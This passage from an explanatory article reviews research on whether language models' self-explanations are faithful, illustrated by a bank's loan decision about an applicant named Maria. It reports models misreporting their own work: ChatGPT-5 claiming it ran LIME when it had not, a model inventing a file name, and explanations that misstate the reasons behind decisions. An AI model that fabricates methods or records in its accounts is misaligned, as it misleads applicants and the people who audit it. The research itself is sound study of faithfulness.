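None of these studies measured how often models invent an applicant or a past, but they found similar inventions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' responses and edited the prompts to find the cause. One model made up a file name because its instructions required a response with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. A bank that required every letter to describe a similar applicant might encourage the same kind of invention.

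A model can also invent the method behind its explanation. Teofili and colleagues collected 20 answers from each model about how it had produced its explanations. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, a method that estimates each feature's effect by testing many altered inputs, and gave the formulas. But some of its answers called the figures "illustrative placeholders". Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a rule of thumb and said it had not run the full method. The researchers concluded that none of the models had run a formal method, so ChatGPT-5's answers could have convinced a bank that the figures came from tests the model had never run.

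One remedy is to start from a real record. CERTA, one of the search methods in the study, finds a record that would get the opposite result and copies its values into the original, a few at a time, until the decision flips. The bank did something similar earlier when it copied applicant C's income and job length into Maria's application. CERTA's counterfactuals flipped the decision every time because it runs the model on each change before reporting it. The combined record may not match any real person, so the bank should not present it as a real applicant.

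Giving a language model the records doesn't guarantee that its text will stick to them, as MetaExplainer's low faithfulness score shows. It would be safer to have ordinary software select the other applicant and insert the figures, and leave only the wording to the language model. The system should also be able to state in the letter that the bank has no comparable applicant, as MetaExplainer did when it found no full matches.

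### What self-explanations get right

A model that can't say exactly where its decision would change may still be able to identify which features matter. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other language models then predicted what it would decide about a similar case from the same dataset, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases differed from the originals in one or two features and were real, except in a set of moral dilemmas.

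The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it would have added 6 of the 20 missing points, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They were 2 to 4 percentage points higher when a model explained its own decision than when a different model that had made the same decision wrote the explanation, which suggests that models have some information about their own decision-making that other models lack.

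However, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the similar case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Across all the models, explanations helped least with moral dilemmas (a 6% gain) and most with diabetes (43%).

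These results are compatible with the failures reported in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. A model might correctly explain that debt counted heavily against Maria without correctly identifying $2,000 as the most she could owe. That explanation would help someone predict the model's decision about her friend, but Maria wouldn't learn from it how much debt she needed to pay off.

### Training models to explain themselves

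Models can learn to describe their decisions more accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose as each of 100 imaginary people would. One of them, for example, was choosing a flat and gave a certain weight to ceiling height. The researchers set the weights at random and trained the model only on the resulting choices, so it never saw the weights.

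When they asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights it actually used. After training on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlation for the other half was 0.74. The original model's answers correlated at only 0.10 with the same weights, so general knowledge about what people want doesn't explain the result. A lender could use a model with this ability to tell Maria roughly how much her debt had counted.

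*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when its description of its behaviour matches what it does. After this training, another model could use the description to predict the trained model's refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. The method can also change the behaviour to fit the description. That may be useful for safety, but it would not help Maria, because changing the model now can't make a false account of why she was refused true.

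Training a model to explain itself can also change its decisions, which might leave the explanations out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations of an earlier version's behaviour while limiting how much the models' own behaviour could change. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the models' explanations fitted the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Without the limit, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

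Gains from training don't always carry over to less artificial questions. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let another model predict their answers to changed questions. Prediction accuracy rose by 35 percentage points when the change removed a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 points for more general changes.

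Karvonen and colleagues had more success by training on a wide range of behaviour. In one of their cases, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses when two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers trained two other models to say whether such an edit would change their own response. Both improved, even on kinds of conversation not seen in training, and did about as well as the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

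The improvement may not come from self-knowledge. When the researchers trained one model on data about a second, it predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model did. This result conflicts with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations, though they compared written explanations and didn't train any models.

Training models to write full explanations, which is closer to what Maria needs, had mixed results. The explanations helped weaker models predict behaviour but misled stronger ones, because they included specific, confident-sounding counterfactuals that were often wrong. The bank could catch a wrong counterfactual by running the changed application before writing to Maria.
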